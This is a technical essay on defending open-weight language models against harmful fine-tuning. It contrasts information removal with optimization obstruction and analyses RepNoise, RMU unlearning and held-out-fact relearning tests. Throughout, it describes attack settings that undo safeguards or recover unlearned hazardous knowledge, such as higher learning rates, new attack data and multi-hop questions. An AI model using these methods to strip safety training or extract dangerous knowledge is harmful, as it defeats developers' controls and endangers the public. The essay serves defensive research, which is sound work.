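# Information removal versus optimization obstruction as strategies for immunizing models

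## Two ways to immunize a model against harmful fine-tuning

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Most people fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons, such as improving the code it writes or having it handle a company's paperwork. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same process to teach a model harmful behaviour or knowledge, or to bring back what the developer had suppressed.

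Immunization is a change that the developer makes to a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, while ordinary use and harmless fine-tuning still work. Researchers have tried two approaches. Information removal tries to leave no recoverable harmful knowledge in the model. Optimization obstruction leaves the knowledge in place but makes training toward harm slow, stalled or unstable. The two can look alike in a short test, since the attacker gets nothing useful in either case, but they should differ when the attacker keeps training.

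### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples, usually prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. The loss measures how badly the model predicts those responses. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) defines harmful loss as the average prediction loss on pairs in which the response fulfils a harmful request. A lower harmful loss means the model fits harmful responses more closely.

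The gradient records, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Zloczower and colleagues ran their attack on 9,000 harmful pairs in batches of eight for three epochs, or 3,375 steps.

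Fine-tuning barely changes a model if the learning rate is very low, and breaks it if the rate is so high that the steps overshoot. The highest usable rate depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes for every direction. For example, a toy loss with two weights, x and y, might equal ½(100x² + y²). A learning rate of 0.01 brings x to its best value in one step but shrinks y by only 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to cut y to a hundredth of its starting value. The trainer can't simply raise the learning rate, because any rate above 0.02 makes x grow with each step. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a learning rate of 1 would bring both weights to their best values in one step. The ratio of the two curvatures, here 100, is the Hessian's condition number, and a high one tends to slow gradient descent. *Limits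 of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of obstruction on this relation, in which more curvature forces smaller stable learning rates and therefore more steps.

Fine-tuning works the same way whether or not the examples are harmful. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests by changing its weights, and an attacker can change them again. The attacker doesn't have to change all of them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" in a broad sense that includes methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

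The early attacks needed little data or money. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reviews one that needed only 100 question-and-answer pairs and another that brought refusal rates on a series of Llama 2 models close to zero for less than $200. The researchers also searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models, in February 2024 and got 267 results for "uncensored" models, a clear sign of demand for models without safeguards. Many of these models had plausible innocent uses such as fiction and role-play, and the researchers found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crime.

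### The four immunization criteria

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues propose four criteria that a defence against harmful fine-tuning must meet.

The central one is resistance, the degree to which a defence prevents training toward harmful ends. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness, f, and a threshold φ, the most harmfulness that the defender will accept. Write M\*(t) for the immunized model after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance requires

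f(M\*(t)) ≤ φ for every t,

so the model never becomes unacceptably harmful, however long the training lasts. Weak resistance requires only that the model stay below the threshold for a certain number of steps. The defender tries to push that number as high as possible, ideally past what the attacker can pay for. Both versions cover an attacker who teaches the model a new harmful task as well as one who strips away existing safeguards.

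Strong resistance means defence against "an unlimited budget of training steps", but only the number of steps is unlimited. The paper's threat model assumes an attacker who has enough harmful data but too little compute to train a large model from scratch. To achieve strong resistance, the paper points to cryptographic methods that stop anyone from modifying the weights without authorization, whereas most of the field has pursued training-based defences.

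Stability means that the immunized model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. Without this criterion, a developer could immunize a model by making it useless. Generalization means that the defence works even though the defender doesn't have the attacker's dataset. In-domain generalization, the easier form, requires a defence built on one set of toxic texts to hold against an attack that uses other toxic texts. Cross-domain generalization requires it to hold against a different kind of harm, such as an attack that uses harmful questions and answers.

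The last criterion, trainability, requires that the immunized model learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original would. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues mark it as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune at all is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still consider it desirable because people with harmless projects would otherwise have an incentive to undo the defence. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes trainability mandatory. Its definition has three requirements, which are primary utility (equivalent to stability), benign adaptability (equivalent to trainability) and "harmful inadaptability". The last combines resistance and generalization, because it must hold under any feasible training strategy and with data that the attacker chooses.

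How strict this is depends on φ. A strict defender sets it at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues say they would not really call that a defence, though they accept it as an early research goal. A method claimed to "reduce" the harm from fine-tuning often meets only the looser standard.

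### A missing fact and a slow model

Suppose the harmful knowledge is the four-digit combination to a particular safe. Model A never saw the combination in training. Model B saw it and can recall it, but its developer trained it not to talk about safes and arranged its weights so that further training makes almost no progress.

An attacker fine-tunes both models on thousands of frank answers about other safes. Model A soon learns to answer, but it guesses the digits and is right one time in 10,000. More training on this data cannot improve those odds, because the digits are in neither the weights nor the data. Model B may take much longer to start answering, but if training eventually restores the habit, it will give the right combination. A test that stops early would favour model B, because model A would already be answering and model B would not.

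Real hazardous knowledge is harder to remove completely than four digits. A model may be able to use general science, which the developer wants to keep, to work out part of what the developer removed, so removal is likely to be a matter of degree. Some obstruction methods aim to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues count this as a successful defence because the attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable.

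The two strategies roughly correspond to the two kinds of resistance. Rosati and colleagues describe safety at training time as raising the number of steps an attacker needs, which is almost exactly the definition of weak resistance. A permanent obstruction would provide strong resistance, but its designer has to show that no amount of further training can overcome it. Successful removal has the advantage that the argument for resistance no longer depends on the number of steps, though it is hard to show that the removal succeeded.

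Most work has focused on obstruction. Of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues survey, only RepNoise and KT-IPA rely on removing harmful information, and neither is among the six they tested. In all 72 of their runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release. These results are strong evidence about the durability of the tested defences, but they leave information removal largely unexamined.

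### What an attacker can spend

"Budget" can mean at least four things, and a defence that is sturdy against one may be helpless against another.

Training steps are the simplest to count. Data needs a separate count because an attacker can run many steps over few examples. Zloczower and colleagues went through the same 9,000 pairs three times, and they note that they varied the length of the attacker's training but not the number of distinct examples. Compute is the total amount of calculation, so it depends on the number of steps and on the calculation per step, which rises with the size of the model. An attacker can also add parameters to the downloaded model, and Rosati and colleagues prove that extra layers can undo a broad class of obstruction methods.

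Attackers can change some training settings without using more computing time. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its immunized models became more harmful when the attacker trained for 20 epochs, and also when the attacker raised the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper describes both as sensitivity to the "attack budget", but they are different failures, because training for 20 epochs takes more computing time than training for five, while raising the learning rate only requires changing one number in a settings file. A defence that works only if the attacker leaves the learning rate alone has not increased the computing time an attack needs. This is why Rosati, Wehner and colleagues advise testers to try learning rates ranging from too low for any learning to high enough to destroy the model.

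Whether a model can withstand unlimited fine-tuning steps is a clear question only if the dataset, training procedure and model size are fixed. If the attacker can keep adding data, the data can eventually include the combination that model A is missing, and the model will learn it. Plain gradient descent can settle at a point where the harmful loss is high but every small move raises it, and then more steps change nothing. Rosati and colleagues point out that a procedure that adds random noise to its steps can escape from such points, so the same model could be safe indefinitely under one procedure but not under another. And if the attacker can enlarge the model, they are no longer training the one the defender built.

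Immunization can't stop an attacker with unlimited data and compute, who can ignore the released weights and train a new model from scratch. At best, it can make attacking the released model take as many resources as building a model without it. Both papers led by Rosati therefore exclude attackers with the resources to train from scratch, and the 2026 paper also excludes those with the resources for distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of the old one. The 2024 paper leaves the first group to compute governance, meaning rules on who gets access to large amounts of computing power. That seems like the right split, although it assumes that training a capable model will stay expensive.

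### Dangerous knowledge and the habit of refusing

Discussions of "harmful" models tend to conflate two parts of the safe example, the combination and model B's unwillingness to give it out. Most safety training works on the unwillingness, teaching a model to decline harmful requests that it could otherwise answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) contrasts this with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge or abilities. Someone who tricks a refusing model into answering can still get the knowledge, but there should be little to get from a model that has truly unlearned it.

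Only knowledge can be removed in this sense. Developers add refusal to a model, and an attacker tries to replace it with compliance. A developer can't remove the ability to comply, because the assistant needs it to answer harmless requests. A developer can remove the specialist knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on. Harms such as insults or crude incitement need no such knowledge, which leaves little to remove, so a defender who wants refusals to last has to rely on obstruction.

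The two most common test sets in this field fall on opposite sides of the line. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,270, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Because a public list of weapons recipes would itself be dangerous, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge when it comes from a defence, because a model can stop picking the right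 answers and still hold what it needs to pick them again after a little fine-tuning.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) provides safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, with many repeats, across 14 categories of harm that range from hate speech to animal abuse. Crowdworkers marked about 55% of the pairs unsafe. They judged harmlessness separately from helpfulness, so an unsafe answer need not be competent. In experiments, attackers train a model on the unsafe pairs, then testers ask it held-out questions and use a second model to score the replies. This mainly measures whether the model complies with the request, and it depends much less on expert knowledge than WMDP-Bio does.

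Results on BeaverTails are therefore weak evidence about WMDP-Bio, and vice versa, so it is worth checking which dataset an experiment used. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, including an unlearning method that came from work on WMDP-Bio. They used it to make a model forget harmful BeaverTails responses, then attacked the model with more BeaverTails data. The defence eroded under that attack, which is a valid finding about refusal but doesn't show how well the original method removes biology knowledge.

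## Representation noising: removing harmful information from a trained model's activations

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, an early defence against harmful fine-tuning that they claimed works by removing harmful information. It takes a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and retrains it so that its internal processing of harmful answers looks like random noise. Earlier studies had found that safety training only bypasses a model's harmful abilities, whereas RepNoise is meant to remove the information those abilities depend on.

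### Activations and mutual information

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, applies a simple function and passes on the results, which are called the layer's activations. Activations change with the input text, even though the weights are the same for every input.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the text that goes into the model, X, and the activations, Z, it is

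I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about which text the model received, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activations. Suppose a model gets a question about one of 1,024 safes, all equally likely. The uncertainty is 10 bits, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the safe. If the activations identify the safe, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 10 bits. The mutual information is zero if the activations are the same for every safe, because seeing them leaves all 10 bits of uncertainty.

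Rosati and colleagues define removing information as lowering I(Z; Y), the mutual information between the activations Z and the harmful text Y. They state that they don't count weights as representations, so their definition covers only the activations the model computes as it processes text, not the weights that an attacker downloads.

### The three-part loss

RepNoise is itself a kind of fine-tuning that minimizes a loss with three terms:

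loss = ℓ_stability − b × ℓ_ascent + a × ℓ_noise

The numbers a and b set how much the last two terms count.

The ascent term is the harmful loss:

ℓ_ascent = average of L(M(X_harmful), Y_harmful)

The loss on harmful text has a minus sign in the training objective, so training raises it and the model gets worse at predicting that text. A model can do this by changing only its last few layers, which leaves the earlier processing intact. RepNoise therefore applies the output head, the part of the model that turns activations into word predictions, to every layer and raises the harmful loss at each one. It uses the logarithm of the averaged loss because the raw value can grow large enough to dominate the other terms.

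The stability term is the same kind of average over harmless text:

ℓ_stability = average of L(M(X_harmless), Y_harmless)

The method keeps the loss on harmless text low so that the ascent term doesn't ruin the model's ability to use language. In the main experiments, the harmless text consisted of refusals and other safe answers to the same questions as the harmful answers. The method masks the shared question out of the ascent and noise terms because the model still has to understand a harmful question to decline it.

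The noise term is the distinctive part:

ℓ_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. N(0, I) is standard Gaussian noise. If the activations for every harmful text followed this distribution, they would contain no information about which text the model was reading.

In practice, the researchers replaced KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates the difference between two distributions from samples. This weakens the link to mutual information. Averaged over all inputs, the KL term equals I(X; Z) plus the distance between the pooled activations and noise, so driving it to zero would also bring the mutual information to zero. The replacement captures only the pooled distance, because it compares a batch of harmful activations with a batch of noise. A layer could give each of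 the 1,024 safes its own fixed set of random-looking numbers. The pooled numbers would look like noise, but each set would still identify its safe, so the mutual information would still be 10 bits.

The researchers trained the main model for one epoch on 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training took just under two hours on four A40 graphics processors, while their strongest standard attack took 26 minutes. They set the weights of the two terms to 1 and 0.001, but the paper's main formula and algorithm swap the symbols for these weights, so it isn't clear which term received the weight of 0.001.

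### Information and the chance of a successful attack

The theory behind RepNoise comes from Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*. They asked how likely training is to carry a network from the solution of one task to the solution of another in a given time. In their experiments with image classifiers, the time needed to fine-tune between datasets broadly followed the theory's predictions. Rosati and colleagues simplified the formula to

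P(θ₀ → θ\*) ≈ e^(−[L(θ\*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ e^(−∫ ∇L(θₜ) dt) dθ

where θ₀ stands for the released weights, θ\* for the weights the attacker wants, and L for the harmful loss. The slides that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues prepared for *Representation Noising* split the argument along the two factors. Static distance depends only on the loss at the start and at the end. Reachability adds up the possible training paths and gives less weight to a path with large gradients.

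The argument is that if harmful activations carry less information, the model predicts harmful answers less well, so its harmful loss is higher. The attacker therefore starts further from a low harmful loss and meets larger gradients along the way. Both effects are supposed to make success less likely, so the theorem's conclusion is that harmful fine-tuning is least likely to succeed from the weights that minimize I(X; Z).

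The proof cites a result that a higher loss means less information, but it depends on the converse, which it assumes without proof. Raising the starting loss also makes the static factor larger, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. With a final loss of 1, a starting loss of 2 gives e¹, or about 2.7, while a starting loss of 5 gives e⁴, or about 55. The formula from Achille and colleagues has the same sign.

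Larger gradients shrink the reachability factor, but the theorem still gives little reason to expect plain gradient descent to fail. In the original formula, if the weights move straight down the gradient, the gain in the static factor exactly offsets the loss in reachability, leaving only a term that depends on curvature. Rosati and colleagues set that term to zero for simplicity and recommended that later work restore it. In their slides, they concede that RepNoise is not an optimal way to minimize the transition probability and that their understanding of training dynamics is "still very limited".

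Even if the theorem were sound, it would mostly be an argument about obstruction. It concerns the chance of reaching harmful weights within a given time, and the researchers require only weak resistance. An argument from removal would have to show that the attacker needs knowledge that neither the model nor the attack data contains, but the proof doesn't address what the attack data contains.

### Results of the main attacks

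Rosati and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model with 32 layers. They attacked it by fine-tuning it for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. A small classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Model | Before attack | 1,000 pairs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 pairs, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
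|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent and stability terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With RepNoise, harmfulness scores stayed at or below 0.13 in all six attacks, and no other defence held up in all six. The researchers had trained RepNoise on the same examples the attacker used, which they describe as the best case for a defender. When they instead trained it on one half of a BeaverTails sample and attacked with the other half, scores still did not exceed 0.12. Withholding whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, from the defence's training data also made little difference.

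The defended model performed almost as well as the original on standard benchmarks. It scored 0.45 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the original's 0.46, and it learned five harmless data-conversion tasks about as well. But it was more cautious on a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. It fully complied with 71% of them, down from 88%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

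As a control, the researchers ran the same attacks on an untrained model with random weights. Its harmfulness reached 0.86 with 10,000 pairs at the lowest learning rate, because it learned to imitate the text in the attack data. A model stripped of all harmful information should be able to do the same, much as model A in the safe example soon learned to give frank answers with the wrong digits. Missing information therefore can't explain why the RepNoise model stayed at 0.12, so RepNoise must have obstructed learning from the attack data.

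The researchers also applied RepNoise to Llama 2 13B Chat and to four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. None scored above 0.12 after an attack, but the researchers note that very low scores often came from models whose output had collapsed. One attacked Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The main Llama model also lost its fluency at some learning rates, including 4 × 10⁻⁵, where the undefended model became harmful but stayed fluent. Losing fluency still counts as a successful defence, but it looks more like unstable training than like a fluent model that lacks certain facts.

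### Depth across the layers

The researchers argue that RepNoise works because it removes harmful information from every layer, whereas shallower defences mainly change the last few.

To test this, they froze some of the layers while applying RepNoise, so that the defence could change only the rest, and then attacked the resulting model. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, the defence worked almost as well as before, and the model scored 0.13 after an attack with 10,000 pairs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Freezing layers 10 to 20 raised the score to 0.55. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the defence failed, and even the weakest attack produced a score of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model.

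So RepNoise does depend on changes to the early layers, though one result doesn't fit the pattern. Freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-pair attack reach 0.67, but freezing all layers from 20 upward, which appears to include the last layer, did not. The researchers ran these tests with a single random seed, so part of the pattern may be chance. The results also can't be used to distinguish removal from obstruction, because changes in the early layers could either destroy information or make the model harder to train.

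They also applied the output head to the activations at each layer to see how strongly the model favoured harmful text there. RepNoise lowered the probability of harmful text fairly evenly across the layers, while training with only the ascent and stability terms lowered it mostly near the last layer. This fits the claim about depth, but the ascent term trains the model on almost exactly this measure, so the result mainly shows that the training worked as designed.

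The most direct evidence for removal comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to classify question-and-answer pairs as harmful or harmless, using 15,000 BeaverTails examples. Probes on a RepNoise model were significantly less accurate than probes on the original model, which suggests the activations had lost information about harmfulness.

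That model was an earlier version, trained with one of the term weights at 4. On the version behind the main results, which used 0.001, average probe accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could be chance (p = 0.065). The earlier version was also much less resistant to attack, scoring 0.65 after the strongest standard attack, compared with 0.12 for the main version. If removal caused the resistance, the model that lost more information should have been harder to attack. The researchers suggest that the main version may have moved its weights "to an advantageous position in the loss landscape", which would be obstruction.

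Another limitation of the probe is that it tests whether activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, not whether the model can write harmful text. A model needs to make that distinction to refuse. When the researchers fine-tuned the undefended model into compliance, probe accuracy didn't rise. They took this to mean that the attack used information the model already had. That is plausible, but the result also shows that probe accuracy can stay level while a model goes from refusing to complying.

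### How the defence failed

Rosati and colleagues report many failures of their own method. Raising the attacker's learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴, with 10,000 pairs, brought harmfulness to 0.74. An attacker could still use this setting, since the model's text broke down only above 8 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling the training time to two epochs also defeated the defence at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and higher.

The defence was just as sensitive to how the developer built it. Against the strongest standard attack, doubling the learning rate used to apply RepNoise raised the score from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second epoch of defence training raised it to 0.78. The random seed also mattered, though it should be irrelevant. The main results all use seed 42, but in the paper's table of seeds, seeds 7 and 17 gave 0.75 and 0.77 against the same attack. Elsewhere the paper describes seed 17 as more robust than that, so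 the exact figures are doubtful, but the paper acknowledges the sensitivity as a limitation. A developer could test several seeds and release the best model, though the tests would have to include the attacks that real attackers end up using.

Changing the attack data was also enough to break the defence. The researchers took 100 questions from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, and used an already compromised Llama model to write the answers. They then trained a model defended on BeaverTails on this data for 25 epochs in batches of 64, about 50 steps, and its score reached 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. When they extended the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI questions, the score on the HEX-PHI attack fell to 0.01. So the defence can cover a new source of data if the defender has samples of it, but the attacker chooses the data after release.

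Defending on BeaverTails also did little against training on toxic text continuations, a larger change in the data. The defended model's toxicity scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.68, and at the lowest learning rate it ended up more toxic than the undefended model (0.63 against 0.40).

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, and the paper's claim that RepNoise protects against this is too strong. The researchers fine-tuned an undefended model and a RepNoise model on about 52,000 harmless instructions, then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Both models' scores stayed low, but the RepNoise model's rose more, from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended model.

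### Information that the weights still hold

RepNoise relies on an inference from activations to weights. If harmful text leaves little usable information in the activations, the argument goes, the model has lost that information and an attacker will struggle to restore it. A tiny network shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose its first layer, W₁, identifies which of the 1,024 safes a question is about, and its second layer, W₂, stores all the combinations. Between them sits a single weight, g, which multiplies the signal:

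output = W₂ × g × W₁ × X

The network gives the right combination for every safe when g is 1. When g is 0, the second layer receives only zeros for every question, so the mutual information between those activations and the question drops from 10 bits to 0, and the output is useless. But W₂ still holds every combination, so fine-tuning on a handful of safes would push g away from zero, and the network could then give combinations for safes that were never in the attacker's data.

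The proof behind RepNoise uses the data processing inequality, which implies that a network's output can't contain more information about the input than its activations do. This holds for a network with fixed weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the inequality doesn't limit what information the activations will carry after an attack.

Achille and colleagues used a measure closer to what a defender needs. They measured information in the weights and defined the distance from one task to another as the extra information the weights must store to solve both. For the tiny network, that distance is small because only g has to change, even though the activations contain no information. Rosati and colleagues took the transition probability from this work but measured information in the activations.

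RepNoise changes weights in every layer of a real model, rather than at a single gate, and may well destroy some of the information they held. But the HEX-PHI attack restored harmful answers with 100 examples and about 50 training steps. That is very little training to learn to write such answers from scratch, so it's more likely that most of the ability had survived.

A test on plain Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, is also evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information. RepNoise cut the model's harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but training on 10,000 harmful pairs at the lowest learning rate raised it to 0.63. Removing information should work whether or not a model has learned to refuse, so the better results on chat models suggest that RepNoise partly protects refusal behavior those models had already learned. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and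 the ones used may have been a poor fit for the plain model.

These results do not show how much expert knowledge RepNoise removes, because BeaverTails mostly measures compliance. By 2026, RepNoise had also fared poorly on hazardous knowledge. In later work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues found that a RepNoise model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 33 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The attack may have uncovered knowledge still in the weights, or the attack data may have taught it again. Determining which happened requires questions about facts that the attack data leaves out.

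## Testing whether unlearned facts are gone or hidden

Most tests of unlearning either question the finished model or count the training steps needed to bring the knowledge back, and neither approach can distinguish removal from hiding. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and asking it about the others.

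### Training on some facts and asking about others

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the combinations of 1,000 safes. An attacker who knows 800 of them fine-tunes the model on those and then asks it for the other 200. The combinations are unrelated, so the 800 can't reveal the 200. If the model now gets the 200 right, they must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger call the attacker's facts T and the held-out facts V. The developer unlearns both groups, the attacker fine-tunes on T, and the tester measures accuracy on V. The attack can work because unlearning often suppresses a whole topic, so training that reverses the suppression of T also reverses that of V.

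They also give a precise definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that the final weights would look no different if the answer had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. This definition concerns the weights an attacker downloads, whereas the one behind RepNoise concerned only activations. Deeb and Roger argue that probes on activations are too weak to detect what the weights hold. Probes on models unlearned with RMU, one of the methods they tested, score poorly, yet people have still extracted the knowledge from such models with carefully written prompts.

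### The datasets and the unlearning methods

The test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. One dataset, Years, asks when events of the 20th century happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain (1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978). The researchers made a second dataset by regrouping MMLU into ten subject areas with little overlap. For a third, they cut 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity down to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The last, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model. For each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but four-option questions for the attack and the test.

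The experiments used three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One combined gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on material to keep. Another trained the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options.

The third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), comes from the team that built WMDP. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forgetting loss as

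ℓ_forget = average over hazardous text of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activation at a chosen layer for the word or word fragment t, u is a random vector, and c sets how large the target is. Training pushes the activations on all hazardous text toward this target, a single meaningless point. If training fully succeeded, the later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous question. A second loss term penalizes any change in the activations on harmless text.

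That resembles the gate g in the tiny network described earlier, which blocked the signal to a layer that still held every combination. The RMU loss doesn't require the weights to lose the facts. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) acknowledges that two related methods may not truly erase knowledge and reports that attackers can recover it.

### How much knowledge came back

Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the material to keep. They then fine-tuned it on T for six epochs at each of six learning rates and used the best result. They report a recovery rate:

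recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate, which is the attacked model's accuracy divided by the original model's, was at least 88% for every method on Years, MMLU and the reduced WMDP set. For example, if the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the attacked model scores about 62%. Guessing gives 25%, so even a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 36%. In this example, the attack still recovers about 81% of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

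The result would mean little if training on T taught the model the answers in V. To check, the researchers ran the attack on a model that had never seen the random birthdays. That model's best score was 31.2%, which is close to what guessing should produce, since picking the best of many noisy scores raises the result by a few points.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the need to preserve other knowledge had limited the unlearning. On Years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept fell to 25%, and the attack still restored the forgotten facts. They also ran the attack on a RepNoise model, where a wider search over learning rates raised accuracy to that of the fine-tuned original.

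A harder test used a model whose knowledge was known to be hidden. Training only the first half of its layers on birthdays brought its accuracy to 98%. Training only the second half then suppressed some of those birthdays, so the layers that had learned the facts never changed during unlearning. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%.

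In the main experiment on Random Birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods' rates stayed below 35%, which is near the guessing level if the original model knew almost all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are more superficial and therefore easier to reverse, so tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is. The attack did recover the facts in an earlier version of the dataset that accidentally gave a few names two birthdays, so small flaws in a dataset can greatly affect the result.

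### A bound that holds at any number of steps

The data processing inequality couldn't support the case for RepNoise, because there it covered only a network with fixed weights. It can also be applied to training itself. Let Y now stand for the answers to all the held-out questions, W₀ for the released weights, D for the attacker's data and R for the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. The weights after t steps, Wₜ, depend on nothing else. If R is independent of the rest, then

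I(Y; Wₜ) ≤ I(Y; W₀, D, R) = I(Y; W₀, D) for every t

The inequality holds because no calculation can create information about Y that its inputs lack, and the equality holds because the randomness adds no information about Y. This applies a standard theorem and is not a result from Deeb and Roger. *LoTUS* (2025), a paper on unlearning in classifiers, applies the same theorem to a model's inputs and outputs.

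The number of steps doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so if the released weights and the attack data together contain no information about the answers, the model will do no better than chance, however many steps the attacker runs. The same is true of the learning rate, the amount of computing and any layers the attacker adds, as long as they carry no outside knowledge of the answers. Of the four parts of the attacker's budget, only data can raise the limit.

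The word "together" matters. Suppose the weights store every combination with the same secret number added to it. Nobody can read off any single combination from the weights alone, so for each safe the definition of removal given by Deeb and Roger is satisfied. But an attacker who knows one combination can subtract it to find the secret number, and then decode all the others. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two sources:

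I(Y; W₀, D) = I(Y; D) + I(Y; W₀ | D)

The held-out-fact test chooses facts so that the first term is close to zero. Any real recovery must then come from the second term, which is what someone who has the data can learn from the weights. Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to information, gives a minimum for this term. A score of 62% on questions with four equally likely options requires at least 0.43 bits per question, out of a possible 2.

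A high score therefore proves that the knowledge was there, which refutes a claim of removal. A low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, because the attack may have been too short or badly chosen.

### Facts that a model can work out

When a safe's combination can be derived from its serial number by a published rule, deleting the combination from a model would achieve little if the model kept the rule and the serial number. The same is true of hazardous knowledge that follows from general science. The developer wants to keep the science, so the weights will still hold some information about the hazardous knowledge, and the bound no longer rules out recovery. Longer training might make the model better at working out the answer.

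Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by limiting their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. They also say their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because abilities are hard to divide into independent pieces. That is a serious restriction for biology, where the dangerous part may be a procedure that a capable model could partly reconstruct.

The closest evidence comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which compared direct questions with multi-hop questions, where the model has to combine several facts. For five unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient ascent, multi-hop questions recovered more unlearned knowledge than direct ones on most of the models tested. So a model that no longer answers direct questions about a fact can still reach it through related facts. The multi-hop questions relied on chains of specific facts, though, and it remains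 unclear how much a model could deduce from textbook science alone.

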